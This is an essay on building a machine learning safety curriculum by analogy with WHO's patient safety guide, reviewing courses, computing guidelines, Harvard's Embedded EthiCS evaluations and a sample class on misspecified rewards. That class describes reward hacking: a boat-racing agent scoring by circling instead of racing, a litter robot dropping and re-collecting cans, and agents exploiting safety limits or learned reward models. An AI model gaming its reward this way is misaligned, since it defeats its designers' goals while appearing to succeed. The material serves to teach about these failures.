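Most of this material forms a complete course, such as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook and online course from an American non-profit. The course that began in November 2025 ran for three months at about five hours a week, according to *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (2025), a notice to political scientists. That is about 65 hours, far more than a lecturer could fit into an existing course. But the textbook's website, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, lets people open each section separately, so a lecturer could assign only the pages on organisational risks.

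BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI risks, offers a shorter course called *Technical AI Safety*. It takes 30 hours, in small online groups, and is mainly for people who already know machine learning or software engineering. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) publishes *AI Safety Atlas*, an open textbook by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024). On the funding site Manifund, its writers said that existing courses relied on links to blog posts and papers that differed in style and technical depth. CeSIA also offers guides for discussion leaders and help with designing a curriculum.

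Shorter material also exists, such as a 75-minute course from Google DeepMind with talks, exercises and a workbook, listed in the online directory *Self study*. At Stanford, Deng and Rivera prepared a single lecture for a general AI course (*Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent*). At Harvard, Donohue taught a class on reward functions within a reinforcement learning course (*CS 184*, 2023).

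| Material | Format | How a lecturer could use it in an existing course |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety textbook | Book in separate online sections | Assign one section as reading |
| AI Safety Atlas | Book with discussion guides | Assign one chapter and hold a discussion |
| BlueDot Impact's technical course | 30 hours in small groups | Borrow an exercise; the whole is a separate course |
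| MIT AI Alignment's reading group | Eight weekly meetings | Borrow a week's readings; the whole is a separate course |
| Google DeepMind's short course | 75 minutes of talks and exercises | Replace one class |
| Deng and Rivera's lecture | One lecture | Teach it as it stands |
| Donohue's module | One class and a homework question | Teach it as it stands |

The last two, both from university ethics programmes, are closest to what WHO meant by a topic. Nobody has yet combined such sessions into a recognised set that covers machine learning safety the way WHO's eleven topics covered patient safety.

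### What the computing guidelines ask for

The closest thing to an international syllabus is *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, from the computing societies ACM and IEEE-CS and the artificial intelligence society AAAI. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, ACM and IEEE have issued such guidelines about once a decade, and colleges worldwide use them.

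ACM's chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out 12 hours of AI for every computing graduate, including three on applications and societal impact. Those three hours must cover at least one application, the uses and shortcomings of image and language models, and an overview of ethics, fairness, trust, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. The chapter has no topic called safety or alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intended). A lecturer can therefore cite the chapter more easily to defend a class on fairness than one on misspecified rewards.

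The guidelines support inserting such classes. They describe "substantial benefit" in teaching ethics and societal impact alongside the relevant methods instead of in a separate session. WHO gave schools much the same advice.

American accreditation may soon go a little further. In July 2026 a commission of ABET, which accredits computing degrees, approved its first criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning. CSAB (2026), which represents computing within ABET, expected final approval on 6 November and for the criteria to take effect in autumn 2027. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) lists "secure, ethical, and responsible AI" among seven fundamental topics that a degree must cover. It does not specify how many hours the topic needs or what students should be able to do. Spain's equally general requirement for patient safety left coverage of the subject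 thin.

Computing departments are still deciding what an AI degree should contain. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) reports that more than a third of AI majors in the United States require a course in AI ethics, compared with just under a quarter of AI minors. CRA's *Designing AI Curriculum Pathways* (2026) came out of two workshops where educators from 29 institutions discussed what such degrees should teach. This is a good time to propose safety topics, since it is easier to get 90 minutes in a course while departments are still planning it.

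### Embedded EthiCS: inserted modules at Harvard

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS is the closest computing equivalent to the WHO guide. Since 2017, philosophers have taught short ethics modules in the university's ordinary computing courses. Grosz and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Embedded EthiCS* that even students who cared about ethics quickly forgot it when they had a technical problem to solve. The founders hoped that repeated practice in many courses would make ethical reasoning a habit.

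For each course, a philosopher and the lecturer choose an issue from the technical material. The philosopher, usually an advanced doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, leads one or two classes and sets an assignment. In an introductory machine learning course, students discussed a hiring procedure whose results correlated with applicants' race, then designed a fairer algorithm and defended their choices.

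The pilot covered 14 courses over three terms. In every course, more than 80% of the students surveyed found the session interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. These figures show that students liked the classes, but they don't show whether students learned to reason better, and they may not reflect lasting enthusiasm. In *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, Lattman reported that few students took the programme seriously and that many found it "funny-bad". Students may be more favourable in a survey straight after class than in conversation with a friend who works for the newspaper.

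Grosz and colleagues found that students took a module more seriously if the lecturer attended and the assignment counted towards the course mark. This usually took the lecturer about three hours. The philosophers worked 14 to 20 hours a week to prepare and teach three or four modules a term. Over a 13-week term, that is roughly 45 to 87 hours per module, though repeating a module takes much less time.

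#### A cheaper version at Northeastern

Northeastern University in Boston, which has no doctoral programme in philosophy, used two permanent teachers instead. In autumn 2021 they taught modules in five courses, often with little help from the computing lecturers. In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues compared 189 students' answers from before and after the modules, on a scale of one to five.

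| Statement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need experts from other disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Before university, I was sure I wanted to study computing (check) | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

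The last question was a useful check on the others, because no ethics class can change what a student wanted before university. Its average still rose by 0.08, as much as the average for considering moral implications and slightly more than the one for consulting experts. Only the changes on values in design and on the law were clearly larger. Scores for considering moral implications and consulting experts also started high, which left little room for improvement. The same ceiling effect weakened both of WHO's trials.

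The study had no comparison group, and Kopec now directs Harvard's programme. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that a university can run such modules without Harvard's resources.

#### Does the teaching last?

Researchers at the University of Toronto found that a first module raised students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with it. Taking several modules in one term did not raise confidence further, and scores fell between terms until another module restored them. These results, summarised in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), suggest that holding one session in each of several terms is a better use of time than holding several in one term.

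Abdalla and colleagues also surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught ethics in some form. Of six listed considerations, pay ranked highest on average and ethical concerns lowest. This shows that an interest in ethics may count for little when people need income. It doesn't show that the teaching failed, because the survey had no comparable group without ethics teaching and many respondents were desperate for any job.

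Better evidence is scarce. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) says nobody has tested whether students taught ethics in theory courses use it in later technical ones, and calls for a study. Patient safety research has a similar gap in evidence on whether students later use what they were taught.

### A session on misspecified rewards

An illustrative session for a reinforcement learning course shows how WHO's topic template could work in machine learning. Nobody has tested the session with students.

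In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer writes the reward function, which defines what earns reward. If the function is misspecified, the agent can score well without doing what the designer wanted.

| Part of the template | Content of a 90-minute session |
|---|---|
| Objective | Understand how an agent can earn a high reward and still fail at its task |
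| Knowledge | Explain misspecified rewards, and why better learning can make the failure worse |
| Performance | Find an unwanted strategy that a reward function encourages, calculate its value and propose a change |
| Case | A boat that scores points without racing |
| Exercise | Calculate and simulate a simpler race, then try to repair it |
| Assessment | A homework question that counts towards the course mark |

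#### The case

Deng and Rivera's lecture uses an example that Amodei and Clark published at OpenAI in 2016. Researchers wanted an agent to win a boat race and trained it to get the most points. The agent found a way to keep scoring without progressing in the race. It had done exactly what it was rewarded for, so a designer who looked only at the score would have thought the training had succeeded.

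#### The exercise

Students work in pairs on a simplified race. The boat can finish in 20 steps, which earns *F* points and ends the game, or it can circle a target forever, earning one point every four steps. As usual in reinforcement learning, the agent discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is just below one.

The value of finishing is *F*γ²⁰. The value of circling is γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² and so on, which adds up to γ⁴/(1 − γ⁴).

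| Discount factor γ | Prize *F* | Value of finishing | Value of circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 8.2 | 24.4 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| 0.999 | 30 | 29.4 | 249.4 |

With a prize of 10, the boat's best strategy is to circle. Most students will suggest a bigger prize, and 30 is just enough. The teacher then changes the discount factor to 0.999, which gives later rewards more weight and makes circling so much more valuable that the prize would have to exceed 254. A better fix is to let the target give its reward only once, but in a real game the designer would have to find every such loophole.

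Students then run the race with code that the teacher supplies. Each pair writes a new reward function and passes it to another pair, who try to score highly without racing. In the closing discussion, they consider the two remedies in Deng and Rivera's lecture. A designer can add explicit safety limits, but the agent may exploit whatever those limits leave out. Alternatively, people can judge the agent's behaviour and train a second model to supply the reward, but this is expensive, and the agent may learn to exploit that model too.

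Teachers could replace the boat with a local example. Donohue's class discussed an imaginary pricing system for a ride-hailing app and asked how its reward function would affect the people who were worst off. She found that teachers had to specify what the system could observe and do, or the discussion became too abstract.

#### The assessment

The homework question uses an unfamiliar case, a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever it picks up litter and can also put litter down. Students have to notice that the robot could drop and collect the same can all day, calculate what that would earn, change the reward function and describe one way the new version could still fail. A student who writes only that "agents can hack rewards" should get few marks.

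Short tests before and after the class would show how much students learned. The tests could use two problems of similar difficulty, with half the class taking each one first, so that students don't answer the same questions twice, as they did in the field test. If the course has two groups, one could have the session a week later and serve as the comparison group that both of WHO's trials lacked.

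### Lessons from WHO's guide

A shared curriculum needs a section for teachers as well as the sessions. In WHO's first trial, the people leading the work spent much of their time persuading colleagues. Machine learning safety organisations have good advice for discussion leaders, and BlueDot Impact shares its facilitator documents and training plans. But a lecturer who wants 90 minutes of a colleague's reinforcement learning course needs to know which class to replace and how the new one will serve that course's aims. The teachers' section could include a suggested safety session for each unit of the 2023 computing guidelines. It should also include notes on what went wrong in earlier classes, as Donohue's module does.

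Every school should teach the same first topic. When schools using WHO's guide could choose their topics freely, many kept to familiar ones. In machine learning, a common introduction would also give students a shared vocabulary. Without one, they could argue at length before realizing they were discussing different subjects. *Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS)*, a short professional course at the University of Southern California, uses "AI safety" for illegal, immoral or unethical outcomes and "AI system safety" for physical harm, illness and environmental damage. The Center for AI Safety's textbook opens with catastrophic risks, including malicious use and AI systems that escape control.

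Teachers should be able to swap in local cases easily, as the Jordanian nursing teachers did. Much of the computing material is American. For example, Donohue assigned articles about Uber's prices and its lack of wheelchair-accessible cars. A lecturer in Nairobi might prefer the report, cited in Deng and Rivera's slides, that OpenAI used Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. That report would suit a class on who provides human feedback and under what conditions.

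The hardest topics need people as well as text. In the field test, no school began teaching quality improvement from the guide's text alone. Misspecified rewards are more like infection control, because a reinforcement learning lecturer already knows the mathematics. Accident models and organisational risks are probably closer to quality improvement. Class Central's *AI Safety* lists recorded lectures from the Center for AI Safety, including one on accident models, but students cannot ask a recording questions. Harvard's solution was to send philosophers, although demand for them now exceeds supply, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025). Several small colleges could share a visiting lecturer, or use a recording and hold the discussion online with someone who knows the subject.

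Translation rules should be clear from the start, and looser than WHO's. BlueDot Impact lets people adapt its materials if they give credit and use their own branding. But it doesn't own many of the readings it links to, so a translator might have to ask a dozen authors for permission. The ethics materials on the University of Toronto's *Modules* page avoid much of this trouble with a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial adaptation. A shared curriculum should use a similar licence and include its own core text, so that translators never need outside permission for the essential reading.

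Organisers should also measure how many computing degrees teach the subject and which parts they leave out, instead of counting downloads or enrolments. BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022, and CeSIA's *Impact* page claims over 1,000 students reached directly. These are respectable numbers for small organisations, but they don't measure coverage across degrees. The Spanish audit of medical syllabuses offers a low-cost way to do that. Two people could check the published syllabuses of 50 computing departments against a list of topics, then ask a sample of lecturers what they actually taught.

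### Where the comparison breaks down

Machine learning has no equivalent of WHO. ACM, IEEE and AAAI can write guidelines and have an audience among universities, but they cannot ask health ministers to adopt a resolution or report their progress. The lack of such a body is a limited disadvantage, because few governments reported adopting the guide even with WHO's support. Much of the successful teaching came from committed organisers at individual schools, and computing departments can have such organisers without a world body.

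The lack of licensing is more serious. A medical regulator can refuse to recognise a degree or to license a doctor, but people who build machine learning systems usually need no licence. Accreditation is therefore the only way to apply the advice about working through regulators, and it is a weak one, since an unaccredited computing degree can still lead to a good job. Employers might have more influence. Abdalla and colleagues cite research suggesting that students dismiss ethics partly because recruiters test only technical ability. If large AI companies asked applicants to find the flaw in a reward function, universities would soon teach that skill.

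Machine learning content also dates much faster than patient safety content. WHO still offers its 2011 text, but the 2023 computing guidelines had to add large language models between their first draft and final version, and they tell lecturers to check for newer advances themselves. By summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment had replaced the week on "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" in its spring curriculum with "Trends & Timelines". BlueDot Impact's advertisement for someone to lead its technical course, posted on the Effective Altruism website, lists keeping the content current among the duties.

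Some parts of a session go out of date faster than others. The boat example is ten years old and still works, and the calculation will be correct for as long as people discount future rewards, but an account of what the best models can do may be wrong by the end of term. A shared curriculum could keep the concepts and exercises in a stable text and put recent incidents in a separate file, with a date and a named editor for each topic. Translators should start with the stable text, because if they spent two years translating the recent material, it would describe systems that nobody uses by the time they finished.

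Machine learning teachers have one advantage over medical teachers, which is that their students can deliberately cause failures without harming a patient. A student can build a faulty agent on a laptop, watch it fail and try again. Teachers can therefore test whether students can deal with a failure instead of asking what they would do.

The lessons about guidance for teachers, a common first topic, local cases and measuring coverage apply well to a machine learning safety curriculum because they don't require an international authority. The lesson about help with difficult topics also applies, but that help needs funding.

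### The case for separate courses

Sessions inserted into existing courses have a weakness that better materials cannot fully fix. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) argues that embedded ethics is so tied to particular contexts that it lacks an overarching framework for decisions across them. Safety teaching could have the same problem. A student might learn about rewards in one course and attacks on image classifiers in another without asking which risks matter most or how several small failures can combine into a large one. The field test schools also found that integrated teaching was less visible.

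A separate course gives students time to connect these ideas. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, 2026) describes a seven-week course at a Japanese science and engineering university that moved from the basics of machine learning to generative models and alignment. In a final project, students evaluated a risk and planned how to reduce it, and one project became a peer-reviewed workshop paper. The evidence of learning is an end-of-course survey, so it is no stronger than the evidence for inserted modules, but it seems very unlikely that a student could produce such a paper after a single 90-minute class.

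Anyone who intends to work on machine learning safety should take a separate course. But an optional course mostly attracts students who are already interested. A session inserted into a required course also reaches engineers who think safety is somebody else's job, provided it counts towards the mark.

A department with one suitable lecturer could have that lecturer teach the optional course in one term and visit colleagues' required courses in the other, starting with the topics those colleagues felt least able to teach.
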